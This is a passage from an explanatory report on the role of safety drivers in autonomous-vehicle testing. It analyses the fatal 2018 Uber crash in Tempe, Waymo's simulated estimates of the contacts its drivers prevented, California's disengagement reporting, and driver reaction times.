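4. It fails very rarely and detects most of its own failures. Even a fairly disengaged driver may be good enough, provided that the car gives enough warning.
5. It essentially never fails. The driver is there in case that belief turns out to be wrong, and it is hard to know how well they would cope.

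In the invented example given earlier, the driver's growing inattention exactly cancelled out the system's improvement. These numbers, also invented, produce a valley:

| The system fails once every | The driver misses | One failure goes uncorrected every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 500,000 miles |
| 10 million miles | 1 in 2 | 20 million miles |

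Between the first row and the second, the system becomes 100 times better, but the car becomes half as safe because the share of failures the driver misses rises 200-fold. In the third row, the driver is hardly any use, but the system is so good that the car is 20 times safer than in the first row.

Not every uncorrected failure causes a crash, let alone a serious one. Victor and colleagues quote a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39.1 million kilometres (about 24 million miles) of car travel. If one uncorrected failure in 50 led to such a crash, the car in the second row would have one every 25 million miles, about as often as ordinary Swedish drivers. The car in the first row would have one every 50 million miles.

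Koopman and Osyk's curves are also hypothetical. They drew one set for drivers who supervise well and another for drivers who supervise less well. The test car becomes more dangerous in the valley than a conventional car with a human driver only in the second set. Whether a real test programme has a valley like this depends on how steeply *p* rises.

Making the car more reliable increases the overall risk only if the share of failures that the driver misses grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. That share can't exceed 100%, which limits how much the risk can rise. The drivers in Wang and colleagues' simulator missed about one failure in seven, so their miss rate could rise at most about sevenfold. If the car became ten times more reliable, it would be safer overall even if they missed every failure. A large increase in risk is possible only if drivers catch nearly all failures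 while failures are common. The experiments in which drivers perform worst therefore give the least reason to fear that improving the car will make testing more dangerous, though they suggest that testing was too dangerous from the beginning.

The evidence supports the curve's direction better than its steepness. People detect fewer targets when targets are rare, and *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists a low rate of critical events among the causes of the vigilance decrement. But in laboratory studies, several targets an hour usually counts as rare. In the example, a driver averaging 25 mph would meet a failure every four hours in the first row and every 400 hours in the second. None of the experiments comes close to covering that range, and none follows the same trained drivers as their car improves.

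One laboratory finding suggests that the valley may be shallower than Koopman and Osyk fear, at least for a while. People who start a task with frequent targets detect more of them than people who start with rare ones, even after targets become rare for both groups. A driver who spent a year with a prototype that often made mistakes might therefore stay suspicious of its successor for some time, while a new recruit who has only worked with the successor might not. If so, a company should worry most when it hires many new drivers for a car that already works well.

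Measuring *p* on the road would be slow and somewhat dangerous. To show with 95% confidence that its drivers miss fewer than one failure in 50, a company would need them to catch about 150 failures in a row. At one failure per 10,000 miles, this would take 1.5 million miles. If the drivers actually missed one in 50, about three failures would go uncorrected over that distance.

Without such data, companies would be unwise to relax supervision just because the car has improved. Koopman and Osyk call that approach intuitive but dangerously incorrect. They think companies should supervise drivers more strictly as the system moves from the second region to the third, and that the need eases only when the car by itself is nearly as safe as a human driver. Bainbridge made a similar point about factories in 1983, suggesting that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment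 in operator training.

### Which errors a driver can catch

A safety driver can more easily notice when the car does something wrong than when it fails to do something right. Drifting across a lane or stopping at a green light is visibly odd, but a car that hasn't detected a stationary lorry looks normal until it should have started to brake.

Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph normally brakes for stationary traffic at a comfortable 0.3 g, so it starts braking 69 metres away. A driver who brakes hard, at 0.7 g, needs 29 metres to stop. The driver therefore has 40 metres, or about two seconds, to notice that the car isn't slowing, decide that it won't, and press the pedal. If the car normally brakes later, at 0.4 g, the driver has only 1.1 seconds. Attentive test drivers need about that long to respond to an alert, and here there is no alert. Drivers can avoid the problem by braking before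 the car normally would, but then they will often intervene when the car was about to brake anyway.

Sudden swerves are even harder to catch. Koopman's slides describe a car on a two-way road that abruptly turns left into oncoming traffic. If the side of the car is one metre from the centre line and it accelerates sideways at 0.3 g, it crosses the line in about 0.8 seconds. The error is obvious, but few drivers could prevent it unless they were already gripping the wheel.

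A driver may be unable to catch even an obvious error. Drivers have a good chance of catching one that is visible from the seat, takes several seconds to become dangerous and has a simple remedy, such as braking or steering back into the lane. Their chance is better if the car has recently made the same mistake. They can probably catch drifting, hesitation at junctions and low-speed creeping towards a kerb. A company shouldn't assume that its drivers will step in when an error is sudden or the car misses a hazard without warning, unless it has evidence that they can.

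*Safety Drivers for Robocars* compares a safety driver to a driving instructor. The comparison is partly fair, but an instructor can see where a learner is looking and can usually guess what they have missed. A safety driver has to infer what the car has missed from the way it moves, or from a screen they may not have time to read.

Companies have the least reason to keep exposing people to gross errors that the car repeats, even though safety drivers seem ideally suited to catching them. A driver who has caught the same error several times in a day will probably be quick to catch it again, but the chance of missing at least one grows with every repetition. In an invented example, a driver who catches 99% of dangerous swerves has an 18% chance of missing at least one if the car swerves 20 times in a shift. Engineers also learn little from the twentieth swerve that they didn't know after the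 third.

The usual argument for testing on public roads is that they produce situations nobody thought to test. According to Koopman's slides, closed courses and simulations cover only situations that somebody has thought of. This argument doesn't apply to a fault the car has already shown several times, because the engineers know about it and can reproduce it on a track. When a car keeps making the same dangerous mistake, the safety driver should end the drive, and the car should stay off public roads until the engineers have fixed the fault.

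## What did the fatal Uber crash in Tempe show?

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, at night. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had not designed its automated driving system to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, although its safety drivers in Tempe routinely met them. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

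The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor logs and video of the driver. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to work out what a safety driver could have done, and when.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact and 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

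| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
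| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no room to steer around it; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The system predicted an object's movement from its recorded positions and the usual goal of that type of object. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. It predicted that an unknown object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Herzberg walked steadily across the road for about four seconds while the system failed to predict that she would enter the car's path.

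The system could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement. Uber prepared its drivers better than its software, with training that included motorised dummies and practice in looking out for jaywalkers. Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company had many chances to learn that people crossed there.

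Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

### Why the car didn't brake

Uber built in a one-second pause called "action suppression" because it worried that false alarms could make a car brake or swerve violently. The pause began when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g), or a more abrupt change in braking than the system allowed. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the safety driver had a chance to take over. But the system didn't alert the driver when the pause began.

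After the pause, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if this would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

This design was close to useless in a real emergency. The pause began only when avoiding a crash already required harder braking than the system allowed. A second later, the car would need to brake even harder, unless the hazard had moved away. In practice, the design left emergency braking to the safety driver, whom the NTSB describes as the "primary countermeasure".

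The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. Police tests found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. If it had braked that hard at once, it would have stopped just short of her or hit her at a few miles per hour.

The car, a Volvo XC90, also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched these off whenever its own system was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

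Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The car often didn't have to stop, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, the standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

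An ordinary XC90 therefore had an automatic backup for an inattentive driver, and Uber's test car did not.

### Could an attentive driver have stopped?

At 44 mph, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond to Herzberg and then braked at 0.92 g would have stopped in 51 metres, covering 30 metres before braking and 21 metres while braking. The car was 107 metres away when the radar detected her.

A human driver might not have noticed Herzberg that early, because the car was still coming out of a long bend and drivers in a bend mostly look along their own lane. The NTSB therefore gave more weight to the point where the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before impact. Herzberg had just entered the lane next to the car's. A driver who noticed her then and took 1.5 seconds to respond would have stopped with 23 metres to spare.

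The same calculation gives the slowest response that would still have stopped the car, depending on when the driver became aware of the danger:

| What starts the driver's response | Distance left | Slowest response that avoids a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing Herzberg when the radar detected her | 107 m | 4.3 s |
| Seeing her as the car left the bend | 74 m | 2.7 s |
| Volvo's collision warning, if it had been on | 49 m | 1.4 s |
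| An alert at the start of action suppression | 22 m | 0.1 s |
| The alert that Uber's system gave | Under 4 m | None |

The NTSB gives a driver who saw Herzberg as the car left the bend at most 1.9 seconds to start braking, rather than 2.7. It appears to have subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the 3.9 seconds available. But a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at constant speed, so the driver had longer than the NTSB thought. This strengthens its conclusion that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

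Marc Green, a human-factors specialist who has worked as an expert witness, disagrees. He argues in *Death By Uber Part 2* that many attentive drivers would also have hit Herzberg. A person on a collision course with a car stays at nearly the same angle to the driver, so they hardly seem to move, and they look small until the last second. Herzberg was also wearing dark clothes, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she came from the left, while headlights point slightly to the right.

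Green supports this with a calculation based on the work of the Tempe police. In a test at the scene, an officer who was expecting a pedestrian could see one from 637 feet away. The police reduced this to 143 feet (44 metres) to allow for surprise and differences between drivers. Green starts from 350 feet instead, applies similar reductions, and gets between 63 and 79 feet (19 to 24 metres), a distance in which hardly anyone could stop.

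However, 350 feet is the wrong starting point. The car's radar detected Herzberg at that distance, and the NTSB established only that nothing blocked the view from there. It isn't the greatest distance at which an alert observer could have seen her. Green fairly objects to the police test because Herzberg would have been further from the car's lane when the car was 637 feet away. But Green also dismisses the police's reductions as a "cookbook" method of unknown validity, so a calculation that relies on them is weak evidence that the crash was unavoidable.

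Even with the police figure, there is more doubt than the NTSB's conclusion suggests. From 44 metres, a driver would have had to respond within 1.1 seconds to stop in time. Drivers of manufacturers' test cars took about that long on average, and many of them were responding to an alert. A driver who took 1.5 seconds would have hit Herzberg at about 26 mph instead of 39, which would have given her a better chance of surviving.

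Supervising a car may also slow people's reactions. Green's *Death By Uber 3* cites a 2009 simulator study by Merat and Jamson in which another vehicle pulled out from the left. People driving by hand responded in about 0.9 seconds, while those supervising automation took about 2.4 seconds. Someone who took 2.4 seconds to respond could still have stopped for Herzberg, but only if they noticed her almost as soon as the car left the bend.

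A driver who was watching the road would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, though this is far from certain. If Green is right that most attentive drivers would have hit her, Uber's design was even worse than the NTSB thought, because in an emergency it relied mainly on a person who could not have helped.

### What the crash implies about the driver's role

The crash is strong evidence against relying on safety drivers to respond when the car alerts them to take over. The fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' analysis of takeover times took an average of 0.69 seconds. The car would have travelled about 12 metres in that time, and Vasquez had less than 4 metres.

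About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Later in the same trip, she missed a problem that the system had not detected.

The gross-errors account fits the crash better, but the error was hard for a driver to catch because the car just failed to slow down. If it normally braked at a comfortable 0.3 g, a driver who waited for it to brake would have had a little over two seconds left to step in. An attentive driver could do that, but it would be much easier for one who had recently seen the car fail to respond to a pedestrian.

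Some evidence also supports the view that the driver was there to reassure people. On March 1, 2018, Arizona's governor ordered companies testing autonomous cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. Companies with a person on board didn't have to submit anything, and Uber didn't. The state treated the driver's presence as a substitute for evidence about the car and didn't ask for evidence about the driver.

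But Vasquez had a real safety role, because Uber's engineers had designed the car's emergency response around a driver who would step in. Relying on the driver probably made the car more dangerous, since engineers who assumed that nobody was watching would have had a much stronger reason to let the car brake on its own.

### How Uber supervised its drivers

Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried the usual two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual. In September and October, after installing a tablet that made it quicker to record events, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. The company said this let it put more test cars on the road. Vasquez had started her training in the passenger seat and began working alone on October 25.

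The NTSB criticised this decision. A second person could have spotted hazards and, simply by being there, reminded the driver to pay attention. The driver also occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Green's *Death By Uber 1*, which draws on a 2022 Wired article, reports that some people at Uber had similar concerns. They worried that drivers working alone would become bored and distracted, and suggested random checks of video from the driver-facing camera. A few days before the crash, at least one supervisor asked to bring back the second person after finding that cars with a lone driver often came back damaged.

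Uber already had the cameras it needed for such checks. Managers told the NTSB that they looked at the videos infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Under Uber's disciplinary policy, drivers who used a phone while operating a car were to be dismissed, but Uber dismissed nine of the 18 and gave the other nine more training.

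Those 18 cases show that Uber knew before the crash that some drivers used their phones. We can't tell from them how common phone use was, because Uber employed 254 drivers in Tempe alone and rarely checked on them.

The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of Vasquez. Her colleagues had never reported her, but they had little chance to see what she was doing once she was working alone. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures how much a driver watches the road.

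Anyone who watched the video of Vasquez's last trip would quickly have seen how often she looked down. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the car hit Herzberg on the next lap. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

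Uber also let its drivers work 4.5 hours before they had to take a break, although American companies typically limited each turn at the wheel to about two hours. The division that ran the tests had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

Uber's crash record may have made all this seem acceptable. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

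### Was the driver's inattention inevitable?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the "probable cause" of the crash, and said that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and had no adequate measures against automation complacency.
- Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
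- Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing.

Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that this contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which accepts that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation. Uber gave Vasquez that task on a route she had completed many times, and took away the second person. Green therefore sees her inattention as a result of Uber's decisions, and calls it "nonsense" to expect anyone to stay focused for 73 laps of the same road. Uber also had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than Vasquez did.

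Green suspects that the NTSB simply blamed the last person who could have acted. If so, it didn't apply that rule consistently. Herzberg also acted in the final seconds, yet the NTSB listed her behaviour only as a contributing factor. The system failed in those same seconds, and the report's findings mention that failure, but its statement of causes doesn't.

Green is right about that inconsistency, and evidence supports the broader argument too. In a 2020 simulator study that Green describes, people stayed alert and avoided collisions when they supervised an automated car that sometimes failed to detect pedestrians. But when the car then braked correctly for every pedestrian until one final failure, most of the cars hit that pedestrian. Vasquez's experience was closer to the second condition, because she had completed the route 73 times.

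Still, this doesn't show that any other driver would have behaved as she did. Almost everyone's mind wanders during a dull task, but looking down for a third of a trip is a much larger failure. According to the NTSB, her phone began streaming a television show before the car reached a public road, so the behaviour didn't develop gradually as she grew tired that evening. Months of uneventful driving may explain why she felt safe doing this.

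Inattention of this kind is also preventable. In the Swedish test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, reminders got people to watch the road, although some still crashed. This weakens Green's claim that nobody could have done better than Vasquez, but it makes Uber look worse, because the company could have kept its drivers' eyes on the road much more of the time and had already installed the cameras to check.

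Green also goes too far in concluding that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". But Part 3 of the same series says the chance of avoiding the crash would "doubtless have been higher" if Vasquez had been watching the road, and the stopping distances support this.

The NTSB has a good case that Vasquez's inattention was a cause of the crash, but a weaker one for ranking it above Uber's decisions. A more attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, and so would Volvo's automatic braking. Uber could have guaranteed only the braking in advance. It couldn't count on an attentive driver in any particular car, since it hardly ever checked. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote in a separate statement that the events were predictable "except for the exact time and place".

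### The case against Vasquez

The Tempe police concluded that the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). Hulu's records showed that her account was playing the talent show *The Voice* at the time. The NTSB found that it had been streaming throughout the trip.

Vasquez denied that she had been watching it, but her explanation changed. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, and that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

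Four years later, Vasquez's lawyers gave a different account in *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022). They wrote that she was only listening to the show, which Uber allowed, and that her personal phone was on the passenger seat. They said she was looking at her work phone, near her right knee, because Uber required drivers to monitor messages from headquarters on Slack. One phone had a black case and the other a gold one, so the lawyers argued that anyone could tell them apart in the video.

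This was an argument for the defence, and it contradicts what Vasquez first said about both phones. If it is true, it changes who was responsible for the distraction, because she was looking away from the road to do something her employer required. It would also undermine the statement of probable cause, in which the NTSB attributed her distraction to her personal phone.

Prosecutors never charged Uber. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office initially stepped aside because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. A prosecutor in neighbouring Yavapai County took over and announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The decision whether to charge Vasquez went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020.

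Phoenix New Times reported that Vasquez's lawyers relied heavily on the NTSB's findings to argue that Uber should have foreseen the crash. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Because there was no trial, no jury decided which phone she was looking at or whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time.

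## How many crashes do safety drivers prevent on real roads?

The best published figures, from Waymo, suggest that its safety drivers prevented about six in ten of the collisions and minor bumps that its test cars would otherwise have had in 2019. These figures rely on simulation because prevented crashes can't be observed.

When a driver brakes and no crash follows, the driver may have prevented one, or the car may have been about to brake anyway. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InterScenes*, recorded both urgent and precautionary takeovers in a production car with driver assistance in Shanghai. They compared about 70 takeovers with more than 1,000 ordinary encounters in traffic. At the closest point, the typical takeover episode was 1.0 seconds from a collision, compared with 3.0 seconds for the typical ordinary encounter. But some takeovers came while there was still plenty of room.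 In one, the driver reported acting on how they expected the situation to develop, and the recording can't show whether that expectation was right.

### Simulating a crash that didn't happen

Counterfactual simulation replays a drive as if the driver had not intervened. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, explain how Waymo, their employer, does this:

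1. The simulator starts from the car's position, speed and sensor data when the driver took over. It runs the software that the car was using at the time to work out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
2. It checks whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.
3. If so, it replaces that person's recorded movements with a model of how people try to avoid collisions.
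4. If the two still touch, Waymo counts a simulated contact and estimates how severe it would have been.

The third step is needed because other people react to what the car does. Suppose a Waymo car slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again, so the vehicle behind never has to slow down. In the simulation, without the safety driver, the Waymo car keeps slowing. If the simulator replayed the recorded path of the vehicle behind, that vehicle might run into the back of the Waymo car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

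### What Waymo found

Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with safety drivers in 2019 and made contact with another vehicle or a person 19 times. In another 27 cases, the driver took over and avoided a contact that occurred when the event was simulated without the takeover. By this count, the drivers prevented 27 of 46 contacts, or 59%, which is one prevented contact every 226,000 miles. Even if the simulations were perfect, the numbers are so small that the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 72%.

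The paper's own totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. They include one collision from 65,000 miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The simulated total also includes two real collisions, because simulations suggested that both would have been worse if the driver hadn't acted.

How much the drivers helped depended on the type of contact:

| Type of contact | Happened anyway | Driver prevented it or made it milder |
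|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 13 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 29 |

In nearly all the rear-end collisions, someone else drove into the back of the Waymo car, often while it was waiting at a light. A safety driver can do little about that, but at junctions they can brake early or steer away if they see another car about to pull out.

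The drivers also seem to have helped more often in the more serious cases. They prevented or softened 13 of the 16 contacts with at least a 10% chance of injuring someone, compared with 16 of the 30 less serious ones, although the difference could be due to chance. Waymo didn't expect any of the contacts to cause severe injuries. California has about one road death per 108 million miles, so 6.1 million miles is far too few to show whether safety drivers prevent deaths.

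None of the three accounts of the safety driver's job quite fits these results. Nearly all the contacts, including the eight most serious, involved a mistake by another road user. In one simulation, a vehicle came the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane late at night and hit it at 29 mph, even though the Waymo car had braked to a complete stop. The Waymo car made no gross error here, and in most of these cases the safety drivers were protecting it from other people's driving. The clearest exceptions are four simulated contacts in which the Waymo car turned right across a vehicle that was trying to pass it on the right.

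### How the drivers' work changed

Google's earlier figures look quite different. Fortune (2016) reported that Google's drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times in its first reporting period, from September 2014 to November 2015. Google's simulations showed that 13 of these takeovers had prevented a contact, and that the software would have been at fault in ten of them. Two of the 13 involved traffic cones.

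*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) reports that Google's cars drove 424,331 miles in that time and had nine accidents. The drivers therefore prevented 13 of 22 contacts, which is also 59%. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 2020 paper counted trivial bumps that may not appear in accident reports.

The change in whose mistakes led to the prevented contacts is more informative. In 2014 and 2015, drivers prevented one contact every 33,000 miles, mostly by correcting the car's mistakes. By 2019, they prevented one every 226,000 miles, and nearly all involved someone else's mistake. This supports the gross-errors account for the early years and suggests that a driver can still be useful after gross errors have become rare. The comparison is rough because the streets, the simulator and the way Waymo described fault had all changed.

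### How far to trust the simulations

Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the simulations could overcount or undercount contacts. The other driver might have swerved in time to avoid some of the simulated contacts. In other cases the simulator found no contact, but a real driver might have been looking at a phone and reacted too late.

The method has a further bias that probably makes the drivers look less useful than they are. The simulator models other people's reactions only if the second step has found an overlap, so it can rule out a suspected collision but can't find one that the second step missed. It also produces a single response in each situation, although real people's responses vary widely. A simulator that gave each case a probability of collision would be more informative, as the paper suggests.

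Waymo tests parts of its simulator. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company uses closed-course tests to check its assumptions about the car's performance. These tests provide good evidence about how the car would have performed, but much weaker evidence about how a tired driver in another car would have reacted. The models of human behaviour are also proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the 27 cases.

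Waymo wants to remove its safety drivers, which gives it a reason to find that they prevented few crashes. But it reported that its cars would have had more than twice as many contacts without them, so it is less likely to have deliberately understated how many they prevented.

Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles were too few to compare the crash rates of cars with and without safety drivers. The chance of at least one contact in that distance was 39% at the simulated rate without drivers and 18% at the actual rate with them, so the single collision that occurred is weak evidence either way.

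Even if the 59% figure is accurate, it applies to drivers Waymo selected for good driving records, trained in defensive driving and continually monitored for drowsiness. It would be a mistake to apply it to a company that supervised its drivers as loosely as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

A newer study, *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025), found many more interventions but doesn't show how many prevented a crash, because the researchers didn't simulate what would have happened without them. It examined 183 interventions by safety drivers over 14,292 kilometres in Las Vegas, or one every 78 kilometres (49 miles). These drivers were supervising human trainees who drove the car remotely for the company Vay. The researchers counted only interventions they considered appropriate responses to a trainee's error, so the study can't show how often safety drivers stepped in unnecessarily.

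The Las Vegas trainees said aloud what they were about to do, which gave their safety drivers an advantage that someone supervising software usually lacks. If a trainee announced a stop and didn't slow down, the safety driver knew at once that something was wrong.

### What California's disengagement reports recorded

For more than a decade, the main public data on safety drivers' interventions came from California. Companies testing there had to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as cases where the system detected a failure, or where safety required the driver to take "immediate manual control". For each one, the company had to give the type of road, who started the disengagement and a plain-language description of the cause. It also had to report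 each car's monthly mileage.

California didn't require companies to say whether a crash would have followed a disengagement. In Waymo's 2019 figures, more than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. The other 27 would have, so there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements in total. Waymo counted every time the automation went off, for any reason, which is much broader than California's definition. But even among the 69 safety-related takeovers that Google reported to the state, only 13 (19%) prevented a contact in simulation.

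The reports are even worse for comparing companies. In the first period, Google had about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles and Mercedes-Benz had 980, while Tesla reported none. These rates don't show whose cars were safer, because companies tested on different roads and for different purposes, and each judged for itself when safety had required a takeover. A company could also lower its rate by testing on easy streets, or by telling its drivers to take over less often, which would make testing more dangerous.

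The California DMV warned against such comparisons in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced the last full year of reports, describing the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports also left out testing in other states and any driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service.

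California no longer requires disengagement reports. New rules took effect on April 28, 2026, and monthly reporting under them began on August 26, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Companies testing with a driver now report:

- crashes
- miles driven
- hard braking by the automated car on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph
- cases where the driver took over because of a system failure.

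California's DMV says in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It argues that companies had to report every deactivation, even precautionary or routine ones. But the old rule's wording covered only failures and takeovers required for safety. If the DMV described the requirement differently from its own rule, companies could easily have interpreted it differently too.

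The DMV has a point that counting takeovers makes a company with cautious drivers look bad, but the new rules may also leave out some of a safety driver's most useful work. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a system failure as a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A driver who brakes for a lorry that is about to run a stop sign isn't responding to a malfunction, so the company probably doesn't have to report it. Most of the contacts that Waymo's drivers prevented in 2019 were of this kind. The new reports will give a better picture of how often the system breaks down, but they will show less of what drivers do when it is working.

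### How fast test drivers reacted

The early reports also included reaction times, which California defined as the time from the alert until the driver took manual control. Dixit and colleagues analysed 652 system failures in Google's and Mercedes-Benz's cars and found an average of about 0.83 seconds. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that three studies of the California data found averages between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds, and that the reports included reaction times only from 2015 to 2017.

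These times are good evidence that trained drivers usually respond quickly to an alert. They are slightly faster than the 1.14-second average that Liang and colleagues calculated for four manufacturers' cars. But they were measured from the alert until the driver took control, so they don't show how long a driver takes to notice a failure that triggers no alert, or whether the driver did the right thing after taking over.

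Mercedes-Benz's drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to react, with a standard deviation of 0.90 seconds. Reaction times can't be negative, so a spread this wide means that a minority of drivers took much longer than average. Several other companies reported only that their drivers took less than a second, which Dixit and colleagues couldn't use.

Reaction times rose as each company's cars accumulated miles, but the correlations were only 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation. Dixit and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust in the cars, which would fit the research on automation complacency. But they didn't measure trust, and the companies may have changed their drivers, routes or alerts over the same months. The data support at most a small slowdown over little more than a year.

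### When the driver makes things worse

A takeover can also cause a crash. In October 2018, a car began moving into the lane of a Waymo test car in Mountain View, California. The safety driver took control and moved into the next lane to avoid it, hitting and injuring a motorcyclist coming up from behind. Waymo simulated the incident and concluded that its software would have avoided the collision.

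Waymo had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it rests on the same kind of simulation as the 27 prevented contacts, so anyone who accepts those should take it seriously too. The crash also has a plausible explanation. The driver was watching the car on one side, while the system's sensors covered all sides at once. Someone who has been supervising rather than driving may also not have checked the mirrors recently.

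Dixit and colleagues list 12 accidents that happened in California between October 2014 and February 2016. Drivers had taken control moments before three of them. We can't tell from the list whether those takeovers caused the accidents, came too late to prevent them, or made no difference.

A driver can also intervene by accident. In June 2018, a Waymo driver working alone apparently fell asleep on a motorway near Mountain View and pressed the accelerator, which switched off the automation. With nobody steering, the car hit the central barrier, and it would probably have been safer without a driver.

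Distraction is harder to count, because a distracted driver causes no visible harm as long as the car drives well. Uber caught 18 drivers using phones even though it rarely checked its videos, and a company that never checks would find none even if its drivers were distracted.

It isn't clear how common harmful takeovers are. Schwall and colleagues don't attribute any of the contacts they report to a takeover, which suggests that Waymo's drivers prevented many more contacts than they caused in 2019. But as the system improves, drivers have fewer crashes to prevent, while every unnecessary takeover still carries some risk. If drivers don't become more selective about when they take over, they could eventually cause more crashes than they prevent.

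### Tesla's crashes with a monitor aboard

A similar question applies to the safety monitors in Tesla's Austin robotaxis. US companies have to report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four more crashes that Tesla had reported by July 2026. One was officially classed as a remote operator collision, so it may be better evidence about remote driving than about the software or the monitor.

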